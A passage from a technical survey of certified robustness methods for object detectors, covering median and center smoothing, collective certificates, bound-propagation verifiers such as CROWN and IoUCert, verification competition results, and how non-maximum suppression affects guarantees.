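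But the attack was also weak, because five noisy copies give only a rough estimate of how the median over 2,000 copies will respond. Lébé and colleagues run DAG for 100 steps in their own tests, choosing the number of steps so that each attack uses its full budget. They also run separate attacks that make objects vanish, create false boxes or change labels. Chiang and colleagues report only the effect on recall. The certificate allows a much larger fall in precision, from 91.93% to 29.73% at the same threshold, so an attack that tried to create boxes might have done more damage.

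The result also has no baseline, because the paper does not report the same attack on the unsmoothed YOLOv3. A perturbation with an l2 norm of 0.36 is very small, and the base detector might have resisted it as well. Lébé and colleagues use an l2 budget of 2 in their example of objects vanishing from an ordinary SSD detector. The true worst-case loss of recall lies between the loss the attack caused and the certified bound, and a single short attack does little to narrow that range.

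### Cost and later work

Each certificate requires 2,000 runs of the denoiser and the detector, or 10 million runs for the 5,000 test images. If together they could process 100 images per second, certifying one photograph would take 20 seconds. Chiang and colleagues describe this heavy computation as a common problem of randomized smoothing. They suggest using fewer samples and replacing the sorting and binning rules with a network trained to assign boxes to slots.

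As of December 2026, no published method appears to have improved on the certified AP of about 4.2% for COCO under l2 perturbations. Lébé and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that certified defences for object detection were still at an early stage because IoU matching, suppression and box-coordinate prediction make guarantees difficult to obtain. Liu and colleagues have since rerun median smoothing on a newer YOLO model, but they used far less noise and did not report certified AP.

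Other certificates cover different threats. *ObjectSeeker* (2022) reports certified recall against adversarial patches, such as stickers, but counts a detection as robust even if it covers only a tiny part of the object. *COMMIT* (2024) applies median smoothing to systems that combine a camera with a laser scanner, and certifies them against transformations of the scene rather than small pixel changes. Neither result can be compared with the COCO figures.

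A better denoiser might be the easiest improvement to try, given how much the simple one helped. *Towards Better Certified Segmentation via Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that combining randomized smoothing with diffusion models, the type of network behind many image generators, raised certified accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points over earlier methods. But segmentation assigns a class to every pixel, so it has no slots to align, while a detector with the same denoiser would still lose certificates whenever its boxes switched slots.

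## Smoothing certificates for overlap, confidence and several objects

Chiang and colleagues take the median of each coordinate separately, leave out the box's confidence score, and count each object's worst case as if an attacker could choose a different perturbation for each object. Three other methods each change one of these choices.

### Smoothing a whole box at once

Kumar and Goldstein (2021), in *Center Smoothing*, treat the whole output as a point in a space with a distance. For boxes, the distance is 1 − IoU, so identical boxes are 0 apart and boxes that do not overlap are 1 apart. A ball of radius 0.1 around a box contains every box whose IoU with it is at least 0.9. The smoothed output is the centre of the smallest ball that holds at least half of the outputs on noisy inputs.

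The guarantee follows from the triangle inequality. Let R be a radius large enough that the ball around the original centre still holds more than half of the noisy outputs after any permitted perturbation. On a perturbed image, the smallest ball that holds half of the outputs has a radius of at most R, because the ball of radius R around the original centre already holds more than half. The two balls must share at least one output, since one holds more than half of the outputs and the other holds at least half. Both centres are within R of that output, so they are at most 2R apart.

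The ball must contain a share Φ(ε/σ) of the noisy boxes on the original image to keep half of them inside it under attack. At σ = 0.25 and ε = 0.36, this share is 92.5%, which matches the percentile that bounds a median from above.

Finding the smallest ball exactly is computationally intractable for some distances, so Kumar and Goldstein pick the centre from the sampled outputs:

1. Run the base detector on n noisy copies and choose the box with the smallest median distance to the others.
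2. Run it on n fresh copies to check that the ball around this box holds enough of the new outputs, and abstain if it does not.
3. Run it on m more copies, measure how far each box is from the chosen one, and read off a high percentile of these distances, R̂.
4. Certify that no permitted perturbation moves the smoothed box by more than 3R̂.

The factor rises from 2 to 3 because the ball around the chosen box may need twice the radius of the smallest ball. Any two boxes inside the smallest ball are within two radii of each other, so a ball of twice the radius around any of them covers the rest. Kumar and Goldstein also require the ball to hold 55% of outputs under attack instead of 50%, and add a margin for sampling error. With m = 10,000, these two changes raise the required share from 92.5% to about 95.8%.

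They tested the method on MTCNN, a pre-trained face detector, with 50 photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. The l2 radii ranged from 0.1 to 0.5, and the noise was half as strong as the radius. At every radius the median certified distance was below 0.2. This means that for at least half of the images, the box under attack must have an IoU of at least 0.8 with the smoothed box on the clean image, with 99% confidence. An output with no box counts as zero overlap, so these certificates also rule out losing the face. Each image took one to three minutes.

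This method suits portraits because it requires consistent boxes under noise. When the radius is twice the noise level, about 99.95% of the noisy boxes must lie within R̂ of the centre. A certified distance of 0.2 therefore means nearly every noisy copy gave a box with an IoU of at least 0.93 with the centre. Boxes for a distant pedestrian in a street scene would rarely be this consistent.

The certificate is relative to the smoothed detector's own prediction. If that prediction, box A, has an IoU of 0.82 with the pedestrian's true box, then a certified IoU of 0.8 with box A guarantees an IoU of at least 0.62 with the true box, by the triangle inequality for the distance 1 − IoU.

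For a single stable box, separate coordinate medians can give a much stronger guarantee than center smoothing. Suppose the noise slides the pedestrian's 100-pixel box sideways with a standard deviation of 3 pixels and changes nothing else. With σ = 0.25, ε = 0.36 and exact percentiles, the medians guarantee an IoU of 0.91, while center smoothing guarantees 0.68, mainly because it triples the distance.

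Center smoothing is more useful when the output has no fixed layout. The distance 1 − IoU works for any two sets of pixels, so it could compare the combined region that the boxes cover on each noisy copy, with no slots to align. But a small object adds little to that region. If a pedestrian's box covers 10,000 pixels and a separate bus covers 60,000, losing the pedestrian changes the output by a distance of only 0.14, so a certified distance of 0.2 would not rule out that loss. The face experiment certifies one box per image, so it does not test this use.

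### Rotating or shifting a car in 3D

*COMMIT* covers detectors that combine a camera image with a lidar point cloud, the set of 3D points that a laser scanner measures. The perturbations are movements of the car in front, which may turn up to 30° either way or stand 10 to 15 metres ahead. Even a modest turn changes many pixels by a lot, so the l2 norm of the change is far too large for ordinary smoothing to certify in one step.

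The method therefore divides the movement into small intervals of 0.1° or 1 centimetre, which gives 600 intervals for rotation and 500 for shifting. For each interval it takes the image and point cloud at one end and adds Gaussian noise of strength σₓ to the image and σₚ to the points. Suppose that, anywhere in the interval, the image differs from this starting point by at most Mₓ in l2 norm and the point cloud by at most Mₚ. The median bounds then apply with

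√(Mₓ²/σₓ² + Mₚ²/σₚ²)

in place of ε/σ. If both noise levels are 0.25, Mₓ is 0.15 and Mₚ is 0.20, this comes to 1, and the median must stay between the 15.9th and 84.1st percentiles. The worst bound over all the intervals covers every angle or distance in the range. The formula allows a different noise level for each sensor, although the experiments used the same value for both: 0.25 for rotation and 0.5 for shifting.

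The method calculates Mₓ and Mₚ from the two ends of each interval, which assumes that no two images inside the interval differ by more than the ends do. A glint on the windscreen that appeared only halfway through an interval could violate this assumption. *COMMIT* acknowledges that the assumption is hard to prove and supports it by comparing randomly chosen pairs of images, so the certificates are guaranteed only if it holds.

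To bound the detection confidence, the method takes the highest score of any vehicle box on each noisy copy. This gives one number per copy, so no boxes need matching. The percentile bound then limits how low the median score can fall, and the car counts as detected if this lower bound is at least 0.8. The highest score can come from a box anywhere in the scene, so the confidence certificate does not establish that the box is on the car.

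A second certificate bounds the 3D IoU, which compares volumes instead of areas. Each box has seven numbers: three for its centre, three for its size and one for its rotation. Median smoothing gives a range for each number. The method then bounds the vertical overlap and the overlap on the ground separately, using an outline large enough to contain the box at every position and rotation in the ranges.

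Like the naive IoU method for flat boxes, this method divides the smallest possible shared volume by an upper bound on the combined volume. Suppose a car is 4 metres long, the predicted length lies between 3.6 and 4.4 metres, and everything else is exact. The true worst-case IoU is 0.90, but the method returns 3.6/4.4, or 0.82. The gap can grow when several of the seven numbers are uncertain.

The experiments used the driving simulator CARLA, with 62 scenes for each kind of movement and camera images of only 64 by 87 pixels. All four detectors found the car in every scene before any attack. The table shows the share of scenes certified over the full range of movement, at 95% confidence.

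| Detector | Sensors | Rotation, confidence at least 0.8 | Rotation, IoU at least 0.5 | Shift, confidence at least 0.8 | Shift, IoU at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoCon | Camera | 75.8% | 0% | 27.4% | 0% |
| SECOND | Lidar | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CLOCs | Both | 50.0% | 53.2% | 61.3% | 48.4% |
| FocalsConv | Both | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A confidence certificate does not guarantee a well-placed box. FocalsConv is certified to report a vehicle confidently at every angle in all 62 scenes, yet an attack that tried 6,000 angles pushed its IoU below 0.5 in every scene. The IoU never fell below 0.3, so the box still overlapped the car but was badly placed. SECOND's zeros for confidence depend on the strict threshold; at a threshold of 0.2, the method certifies it in every scene for both movements.

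CLOCs is the only detector with both confidence and IoU certificates over the full ranges. For rotation, 31 scenes have a confidence certificate and 33 have an IoU certificate. *COMMIT* does not report how many scenes have both, so the number could be anywhere from 2 to 31.

The IoU bound is also loose. Under the rotation attack, CLOCs kept an IoU of at least 0.5 in 98.4% of scenes, but the method certified this for only 53.2%. At an IoU threshold of 0.8, CLOCs still met the threshold in 67.7% of scenes under attack, but the method certified no scene for any detector. The confidence bound is tight, since the attack and certificate figures are both 50.0%.

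Smoothing has mixed effects on CLOCs. For rotations up to 20°, the ordinary detector's confidence stayed above 0.8 in every scene, while the smoothed detector's did so in only half. At 30°, the share of scenes fell to 3.2% for the ordinary detector but remained at half for the smoothed one.

*COMMIT* is the better choice when the threat is a physical movement that can be described by one number and rendered by a simulator. It needs 600,000 noisy inputs to certify one scene against rotation alone. Covering rotation and shifting together at the same resolution would take 300,000 combinations of intervals, or 300 million noisy inputs. The 2025 conference version of *COMMIT* adds a third fusion model, MVX-Net, and proposes extending the method to several objects by aligning boxes as Chiang and colleagues do.

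### One perturbation for every object

An inequality shows why certified recall can overstate the damage from a single perturbation. Let safeₙ(x′) be 1 if object n is still correctly detected on the perturbed image x′, and 0 otherwise. Then

min over x′ of Σ safeₙ(x′) ≥ Σ (min over x′ of safeₙ(x′)).

The left side is the number of objects that survive the worst single perturbation. On the right side, the attacker can use a different perturbation for each object, so the number is never higher. A collective certificate is designed to prove a number closer to the left side.

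Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues (2023), in *Collective Robustness Certificates*, describe the first collective certificate, which dates from 2021. They apply it to networks that classify each node of a graph using only nearby nodes. An attacker who wants to change many predictions must therefore spread a limited number of changes across the graph. On Citeseer, a standard test graph, the collective certificate raised the average number of feature changes the guarantee could cover from 7 to 351.

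In most image networks, every pixel can influence every output, even if nearby pixels matter most. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (Schuchardt, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2022) uses this weaker kind of locality by smoothing each part of the output with its own pattern of noise, light in the region that matters most to it and heavy elsewhere. Heavy noise on a region makes the output less sensitive to changes there, so those changes have a lower weight in the certificate.

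Suppose a street photograph has a pedestrian in the left half and a car in the right half, and each object's certificate holds while ε/σ is below 1.44. With σ = 0.25 everywhere, both certificates stop holding at ε = 0.36, wherever the perturbation falls in the image, so collective counting gives no improvement.

Now smooth the pedestrian's box with σ = 0.25 on the left half and σ = 1 on the right, and the car's box the other way round. Let a be the squared l2 norm of the change to the left half and c that of the change to the right half. Each squared change is divided by the squared noise level, as in *COMMIT*'s formula for two sensors, so the certificates hold while

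- pedestrian: 16a + c < 2.07
- car: a + 16c < 2.07

An attacker who puts the whole perturbation in the left half can exceed the pedestrian's limit at size 0.36, and the same is true for the car in the right half. Exceeding both limits at once requires a and c to be about 0.122 each, for a total size of √0.244, or 0.49. For perturbation sizes between 0.36 and 0.49, counting the objects separately guarantees neither of them, while the collective certificate guarantees that at least one survives. This assumes that the detector still finds each object when the other half of the image is very noisy.

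The benefit grows with the number of objects. If five objects depended on five separate regions, and breaking each certificate required a change of size 0.36, an attacker with a total budget of 0.5 could break only one. At least four objects would remain certified, compared with none if each object were counted separately. For larger problems, Schuchardt and colleagues use a linear program with some variables restricted to 0 or 1 to find the division of the budget that breaks the most certificates.

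The result gives the number of objects that remain detected but does not identify them. It could therefore raise certified recall over a test set, but guaranteeing that the detector will find a particular pedestrian still requires a certificate for that pedestrian alone.

Schuchardt and colleagues tested localized smoothing on image segmentation, using 100 photographs from the Pascal VOC collection at half size. In one comparison, the certificates reached a maximum radius of 0.45 when counted separately and 1.15 when combined. The method required a lot of computation, because dividing each image into 3 by 5 cells meant using 15 noise patterns with 10,240 noisy copies each. When ordinary smoothing was given the same total of 153,600 copies, it did better than localized smoothing at most accuracy levels. Center smoothing had a worse trade-off between accuracy and robustness than either method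 on a network that processes each quarter of the image separately.

As of December 2026, no published work appears to have applied a collective certificate to an object detector. In their 2026 review of related work, Lébé and colleagues single out two detector certificates, worst-case IoU for one object and median smoothing. Neither combines objects as a collective certificate does.

The median bounds already have the right form, and the 3 by 3 location bins of Chiang and colleagues would be natural regions. Nine noise patterns with 2,000 copies each would take 18,000 detector runs per image. Slot alignment could be a harder problem, because heavy noise far from the pedestrian would produce more false boxes, and any that fell in the pedestrian's bin could shift the pedestrian's box to another slot.

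## Proving bounds on a network's raw scores and boxes

Bound propagation proves ranges for the box coordinates and scores that the base detector computes, without adding noise. A successful proof applies to the base detector itself, whereas a smoothing certificate applies only to the smoothed detector. The guarantee from bound propagation also does not depend on random samples. Both ranges are needed because a box's coordinates determine its overlap with the object, and its score determines whether the detector reports it.

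### From intervals to linear bounds

A toy example shows how the main methods differ. Let x be a change in brightness, scaled so that −1 is the darkest permitted version of the image and 1 the brightest. Suppose one candidate box has the score

s = 0.5 + 0.4 × ReLU(x) − 0.2x.

ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. The score is 0.5 on the original image and rises to 0.7 at both extremes of x, so a confidence threshold of 0.4 never removes the box. The verifier has to prove this without trying every x.

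Plain interval arithmetic bounds each term separately. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, and −0.2x lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so the score must lie between 0.3 and 1.1. The lower bound is below the threshold, so the proof fails. But the score could reach 0.3 only if ReLU(x) were 0 while x was 1, which is impossible.

CROWN, the best-known linear method, bounds each ReLU between two straight lines. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and at least 0. Suppose a network's score is 0.5 + 0.4 ReLU(x) − 0.2x. Replacing ReLU(x) with the upper line gives 0.5 + 0.2x + 0.2 − 0.2x, where the x terms cancel to leave an exact upper bound of 0.7. The lower line gives 0.5 − 0.2x, so the lower bound is 0.3, although the true minimum is 0.5.

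Any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 is also a valid lower bound on ReLU. With a slope of 0.5, the x terms cancel again and the lower bound becomes 0.5, which proves the property. The verifier α,β-CROWN searches for good slopes using the same kind of optimisation that trains neural networks.

In a deep network, CROWN starts at the output and substitutes these lines layer by layer until it has a formula in the input alone. This preserves dependencies that intervals lose, but takes more computation because CROWN repeats the substitution for each layer whose ranges it needs. CROWN-IBP is a faster compromise that uses plain intervals for the inner layers and linear bounds only for the final output.

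YOLOv3 uses a variant called LeakyReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small number instead of replacing them with 0. Earlier tools always used that number as the slope of the lower line. Brückner and colleagues prove that a slope of 1 leaves a smaller area between the function and the line whenever the input range extends further above zero than below it. For example, if the number is 0.1 and the input lies between −1 and 3, a slope of 1 reduces the area from 4.05 to 0.45.

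### Branch and bound

When the bounds are too loose to decide a case, the verifier can split it into smaller cases. In the toy example, splitting the range at x = 0 makes ReLU exactly a straight line in each half. The score is 0.5 − 0.2x in the darker half and 0.5 + 0.2x in the brighter half. Both formulas give a range of 0.5 to 0.7, so even plain CROWN now proves the property.

Branch and bound repeats this step. The verifier bounds each part, sets aside the parts it can prove and splits the rest. It stops when it has proved every part, found a counterexample or run out of time. It can split the permitted inputs, as here, or split on a neuron by treating positive and negative inputs to one ReLU as separate cases. Input splitting suits problems where only a few inputs can vary, while neuron splitting is usually better when thousands of pixels can change independently.

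The 2026 verification competition gives an idea of how much splitting helps. One set of 186 problems tests ACAS Xu, a family of small networks that advise aircraft on how to avoid collisions. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, looks for counterexamples and then applies linear bounds without splitting. According to Ladner and colleagues, it proved 54 properties, while α,β-CROWN, which splits, proved 139 and found counterexamples to the other 47.

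### Which box comes first

Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues test networks that output one box and no score, so they have no scores to bound. SSD and YOLO propose many boxes, and a perturbation may change which one scores highest. Brückner and colleagues handle this by using score ranges in their verifier, IoUCert.

In the street photograph, box A has an IoU of 0.82 with the pedestrian and box B only 0.43. Suppose that under all permitted brightness changes, A scores between 0.5 and 0.9, B between 0.7 and 0.8, and the box on the lamp post between 0.1 and 0.3. The lamp post box can never score highest because B always scores at least 0.7. Either A or B could score highest, so both must pass.

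In general, IoUCert keeps every box whose highest possible score exceeds the highest lower bound among all the boxes. It then bounds each contender's class scores and its IoU with the ground-truth box, and gives one of three verdicts:

- robust, if every contender is certain to have enough overlap, a high enough class score and the right class;
- non-robust, if no contender can reach the IoU threshold, none can reach the score threshold, or all have the wrong class;
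- unknown, in every other case.

An unknown verdict leads to a split. The table continues the example, assuming that A always overlaps the pedestrian enough and B never does.

| Part of the brightness range | Box A's score | Box B's score | Contenders | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole range | 0.50–0.90 | 0.70–0.80 | A and B | Unknown |
| Brighter half | 0.80–0.90 | 0.70–0.75 | A | Robust |
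| Darker half | 0.50–0.80 | 0.75–0.80 | A and B | Unknown |
| Darkest quarter | 0.50–0.65 | 0.78–0.80 | B | Non-robust |

The last row shows that every image in the darkest quarter makes the detector report box B, so each one is a counterexample.

Bounding each score separately also loses information about how the scores change together. Suppose dimming the image lowers both scores by up to 0.2, but A's score always stays 0.05 above B's. A then ranges from 0.60 to 0.80 and B from 0.55 to 0.75. Because these ranges overlap, IoUCert must treat B as a possible top scorer, even though B never outscores A. A direct bound on the difference between the two scores could rule B out without splitting the dimming range, whereas IoUCert has to split it until the score ranges no longer overlap.

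IoUCert assumes that the image contains one object. With several objects, the verifier would also have to work out which boxes suppress which.

### Runway boxes under pixel noise

The networks of Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues show how much the choice of bounding method matters. The researchers chose 40 synthetic images of clear-weather approaches to Reykjavík's domestic airport, between 0.33 and 1.08 nautical miles from the runway. They counted a box as certified if its exact worst-case IoU was at least 0.5.

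| Perturbation | Size | Plain intervals | CROWN-IBP | CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White noise | 0.0004 | 0% | 8.3% | 97.2% |
| White noise | 0.0006 | 0% | 0% | 75.0% |
| White noise | 0.0008 | 0% | 0% | 27.8% |
| Brightness | 0.004 | 0% | 0% | 94.4% |
| Brightness | 0.006 | 0% | 0% | 86.1% |
| Brightness | 0.008 | 0% | 0% | 66.7% |
| Contrast | 0.01 | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Contrast | 0.02 | 0% | 0% | 58.8% |
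| Contrast | 0.03 | 0% | 0% | 38.1% |

Plain intervals certified nothing, even at the smallest noise levels. All the noise levels are tiny; if pixel values run from 0 to 1, noise of 0.0008 is a fifth of one brightness step in an ordinary image file. The samples are also small. The white-noise rates match 35, 27 and 10 boxes out of 36, so one image changes a rate by almost 3 percentage points.

The method bounds each image once, without splitting the problem into smaller cases, and at noise of 0.0008 this leaves 72.2% of the boxes undecided. Some of these boxes may be vulnerable, while others may be safe but have bounds too loose to prove it.

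The companion test on handwritten digits used smaller images (90 by 90 pixels) but had lower certification rates, so image size alone does not determine how hard a detector is to certify. CROWN certified every digit box at noise of 0.0002, 66.6% at 0.0004 and 7.7% at 0.0006.

Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues call the detector's instability far from the runway a design flaw and suggest two remedies. One is a safety net, a separate system that monitors the detector in operation. The other is certified training, which computes the bounds during training and uses them to train the network for a high guaranteed IoU.

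Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues also consider the landing system's second network, which finds the runway's corners in the cropped image. A separate study had verified a network of this kind. The box detector passed on every image at white noise of 0.0002, but the second network did so only at 0.00000001, which is 20,000 times lower. Cohen and colleagues take the smaller figure as the limit for the whole system and call this a naive combination.

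Even that figure is not a proof for the whole system, because a proof for a fixed crop does not cover shifted crops. When the detected box moves, the crop moves with it, which can change the second network's input by far more than the original noise.

### SSD and YOLO under brightness, contrast and blur

Brückner and colleagues verified detectors much closer to ordinary ones. They trained an SSD model with 11.3 million parameters and two YOLOv3-tiny models with 8.7 million each to find runways. They also tested a simplified YOLOv2 network on everyday photographs. They chose 50 images for each model, and for the runway models they chose only images that the detector got right without perturbation. The table shows how many of the 50 they proved robust.

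| Model | Brightness 0.1 | Brightness 0.3 | Brightness 0.5 | Contrast 0.1 | Contrast 0.3 | Contrast 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD, 128 by 128 pixels | 40 | 9 | 0 | 42 | 30 | 14 |
| Simplified YOLOv2 | 47 | 28 | 4 | 50 | 48 | 36 |
| YOLOv3-tiny, 64 by 64 pixels | 50 | 50 | 47 | 50 | 50 | 49 |
| YOLOv3-tiny, 128 by 128 pixels | 50 | 42 | 40 | 50 | 43 | 40 |

They tested motion blur only on the YOLOv3-tiny models. Across four blur directions at the highest strength, the smaller model stayed correct on 43 to 47 images and the larger one on 44 to 49.

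Only three of the 5,600 published checks on these four models timed out without a verdict, all for SSD at a brightness strength of 0.5. Nearly all the images that IoUCert did not certify are therefore real failures, whereas the white-noise tests left some boxes undecided.

Reaching these verdicts can take a long time. Checking SSD took a mean of 29 seconds per image at a brightness strength of 0.01 and 731 seconds at 0.1, on a computer with a high-end graphics card. Stronger perturbations can be quicker to check because counterexamples are easier to find. At a strength of 1.0, all 50 SSD images failed, in a mean of 6 seconds each.

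The larger YOLOv3-tiny model was more accurate than the smaller one, with an average precision of 98.8% against 86.6% at an IoU threshold of 0.5, but it was less robust to changes in brightness and contrast. The comparison does not isolate the effect of resolution, because the researchers cropped the smaller model's images.

Testing only fifty images also leaves much uncertainty about how robust a model is on other images. If 40 of 50 randomly chosen images are robust, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 67% to 89%. For the runway models, that share covers only images the detector already gets right.

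Standard versions of the runway models shrink the image with max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small block. Brückner and colleagues replaced it with average pooling, which is linear, so bound propagation can represent it exactly.

Using average pooling instead of max pooling hardly affected accuracy but made verification much easier. The smaller YOLOv3-tiny model had an average precision of 86.6% with average pooling and 86.9% with max pooling. At a brightness strength of 0.3, IoUCert proved all 50 images robust for the average-pooling model in a mean of 56 seconds. For the max-pooling model, it proved 15, found two failures and timed out on 33, with a mean time of 1,602 seconds. Anyone who wanted similar results for an existing detector with max pooling would probably have to change and retrain it.

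### One brightness value or thousands of free pixels

A brightness change has one free value, while white noise on the runway images of Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues has 196,608. The brightness strength of 0.1 in the IoUCert study is therefore not comparable with the white noise strength of 0.0008 in theirs, and the gap between the two figures does not show that IoUCert is more than 100 times better.

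White noise can change the output of a network's first layer more than a brightness change of the same size. Suppose a filter detects edges by subtracting one pixel from its neighbour. Brightening both by ε leaves the result unchanged, but white noise can raise one by ε and lower the other by ε, which changes the result by 2ε. More generally, brightening every pixel by ε changes a filter's output by ε times the absolute value of the sum of its weights, while noise can change it by up to ε times the sum of their absolute values. The second number is never smaller and can be far larger when the weights have mixed signs.

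Splitting the problem is also much easier with one free value. A verifier can divide a brightness range into 100 parts and solve 100 smaller problems. Halving the range of every pixel value in the white-noise problem would create 2¹⁹⁶˒⁶⁰⁸ smaller problems. The wildfire properties in *veriFIRE* have two free values.

A brightness change depends on a single value, but after the first step, plain intervals treat the pixels as if each could change separately, which loosens the bounds. This helps explain why CROWN-IBP certified no runway boxes under brightness changes in tests by Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues.

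### The YOLO benchmark

The annual verification competition includes a YOLO benchmark built on one simplified YOLOv2 network. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the benchmark and trained the network on attacked images. In 2026 the benchmark contained 72 problems with a total time limit of six hours, an average of five minutes each.

The benchmark requires only one raw candidate to keep detecting the object, whereas IoUCert requires every box that could rank first to be correct. For example, if box A's confidence stays at or above 0.5, the competition's property can hold even though a badly placed box B scores 0.8 and becomes the detector's output. Brückner and colleagues object that the competition's detector benchmarks target particular boxes and class predictions instead of the whole detector. Their YOLOv2 results apply the stricter requirement to the same network, on images with one object.

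More tools now enter the competition's YOLO benchmark. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* placed it in the extended track, for benchmarks that fewer than half of the participants had voted to include in the regular track. According to the teams' own descriptions, two of the seven tools, α,β-CROWN and PyRAT, attempted it. In 2026 YOLO moved to the regular track, and seven of the thirteen tools entered it. α,β-CROWN won the regular track in both years, but that ranking combines many benchmarks, so it is weak evidence of how well any tool handles detectors.

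### Other verifiers for detectors

Several groups have applied similar methods to simpler detectors. Chowdhury, Khandelwal and D'Souza (2025) use ImageStars, which represent a set of images with linear constraints, and compute how each layer transforms the set. Brückner and colleagues report that this work and that of Elboher and colleagues used toy models without the anchors and multi-scale outputs of real detectors.

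In *Towards Certified Object Detectors*, Nirala and Sarkar (2025) apply a form of interval propagation that needs no branching to a YOLO-based runway detector. This method is fast, but the runway results above suggest that plain intervals are far too loose for a network trained in the ordinary way. For intervals alone to certify a detector, it has to be trained to keep its bounds tight. Brückner and colleagues also list this work among methods that do not scale to realistic detectors.

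*LipSSD* does not bound how far a box can move, so it cannot give a range for the box's coordinates or a worst-case IoU. Its evidence that boxes are robust comes from testing with attacks rather than from certificates.

### Rounding errors and software bugs

A proof about a network usually assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers at every step. In 2025 the competition's organisers found that the same counterexample could give different outputs on different hardware, and so violate a property on one machine but not another. Since 2026 they have checked counterexamples in a fixed software environment. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that results for cases very close to a boundary can still depend on numerical details. Some tools, such as PyRAT when it runs on an ordinary processor, also account for rounding in their proofs.

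Verifiers can also have bugs. The 2026 competition included 60 problems designed to expose tools that report false proofs, some with counterexamples that standard attacks struggle to find. The organisers counted one answer from α,β-CROWN and eight from NeuralSAT as wrong. Vibecheck, which researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code, made no errors on these problems and finished second in the regular track. In the longer term, the organisers want tools to produce proofs that others can check.

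### Current limits

Parameter counts are a poor guide to what a verifier can handle. The runway network of Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues has about 16.9 million parameters, calculated from the layers they list, which is more than the SSD model that IoUCert verified. But it is much simpler than SSD, with only five layers with ReLUs and one output box. More than 99% of its parameters belong to a single fully connected layer, which is linear apart from its final ReLU.

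Resolution is a more obvious limit. Brückner and colleagues describe 128 by 128 pixels as relatively high for complete verification, but a common YOLO input is 640 by 640, which has 25 times as many pixels. A runway or pedestrian that is easy to see at that size may cover only a few pixels once the image is shrunk to 128 by 128. Verifying a detector on the smaller images does not certify a detector that runs on the larger ones.

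In newer architectures, attention layers and anchor-free prediction heads are also hard to bound tightly. IoUCert's change of variables relies on the box formulas of SSD, YOLOv2 and YOLOv3, so a detector with a different formula would need its own derivation.

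## Accounting for non-maximum suppression

Proven ranges for every candidate box do not yet guarantee anything about the final boxes, because suppression compares candidates with one another.

### How a change in scores can hide the pedestrian

Suppose the detector proposes two new candidates for the pedestrian's 100 by 100 pixel box, both labelled "pedestrian". Box A covers the left 80% of the true box and box B the left 40%, and neither extends beyond it. Their IoUs with the true box are therefore 0.8 and 0.4. B lies inside A and is half its size, so their IoU with each other is 0.5. The suppression threshold is 0.45, the confidence threshold is 0.25, and a detection needs an IoU of 0.5 with the true box.

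On the original photograph, A scores 0.80 and B scores 0.75, so non-maximum suppression deletes B and the detector finds the pedestrian. Suppose a verifier proves that no permitted perturbation moves either box, that A always scores between 0.75 and 0.85, and that B always scores between 0.70 and 0.82. B could then score 0.82 while A scores 0.80, in which case suppression deletes A. The only final box covers 40% of the pedestrian, so the pedestrian counts as missed, even though both candidates stayed well above the confidence threshold and A still had the right class and an IoU of 0.8.

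Another box can prevent B from deleting A. For example, a box C of the same height could start 30 pixels to the pedestrian's left and end 35 pixels inside her box. It would have an IoU of 0.5 with B but only 0.32 with A. If C scores 0.90, it deletes B but not A, so the detector still finds the pedestrian. A method that checks boxes only in pairs will not account for this and will fail to issue some valid certificates.

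### Three ways to avoid the analysis

Chiang and colleagues include suppression in the black box that they smooth, so a swap between A and B changes the coordinates. The final box's right edge is at 80 pixels on noisy copies where suppression keeps A and at 40 where it keeps B. If it keeps B on just 102 of the 2,000 copies, the lower bound on that edge falls to 40, the worst-case IoU falls to 0.4, and the pedestrian detection loses its certificate.

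Brückner and colleagues assume that the image contains one object and keep only the top-scoring box. That box could be B, whose IoU is too low, so the method correctly gives no certificate here. But if a second pedestrian elsewhere had the top-scoring box, that box would give no information about the first pedestrian. They leave suppression among several objects to future work.

The YOLO benchmark in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* checks only the raw outputs, so its property would hold here even though the detector can miss the pedestrian.

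### The safe set

Liu and colleagues analyse suppression directly. They first estimate by sampling a range for every number in the network's raw output, then check whether any output within those ranges could lose the object. They do not follow the deletions one by one. Instead they use three rules that the result of suppression must satisfy:

1. Every final box scores at least the confidence threshold.
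2. If suppression deletes a box that passed the confidence threshold, some final box of the same class has at least the same score and an IoU with the deleted box of at least 0.45.
3. Two final boxes of the same class always have an IoU below 0.45.

They then define a safe set of candidate boxes. A candidate belongs to the set if it meets two conditions for every output within the ranges. First, it must have the right class, pass the confidence threshold and overlap the true box enough. Second, any other candidate that could delete it must also overlap the true box enough.

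One box in the safe set is enough to guarantee detection. Suppose A is in the set, and take any output within the ranges. If A survives suppression, it detects the pedestrian. If it does not, the second rule guarantees that a final box of the same class overlaps A and scores at least as high. That box cannot be bad, because then A would not be in the safe set, so it overlaps the pedestrian enough to detect her.

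To check whether a box is safe, Liu and colleagues calculate two values. The first, τ₁, is the box's lowest possible IoU with the true box, set to zero if the box could have the wrong class or fall below the confidence threshold. The second, τ₂, is the lowest possible IoU with the true box among all the candidates that could delete it, or 1 if there are none. The smaller of the two is the box's guaranteed overlap, and the object's guarantee is the highest of these among all the candidates. In the table, box B varies while A keeps its score range of 0.75 to 0.85.

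| Share of the pedestrian that B covers | B's score | τ₁ for A | τ₂ for A | Guaranteed IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.70–0.82 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 60% | 0.70–0.82 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 40% | 0.60–0.70 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |

In the second row B can still delete A, but at a threshold of 0.5 this does no harm because B is also a correct detection. In the third row B can never outscore A.

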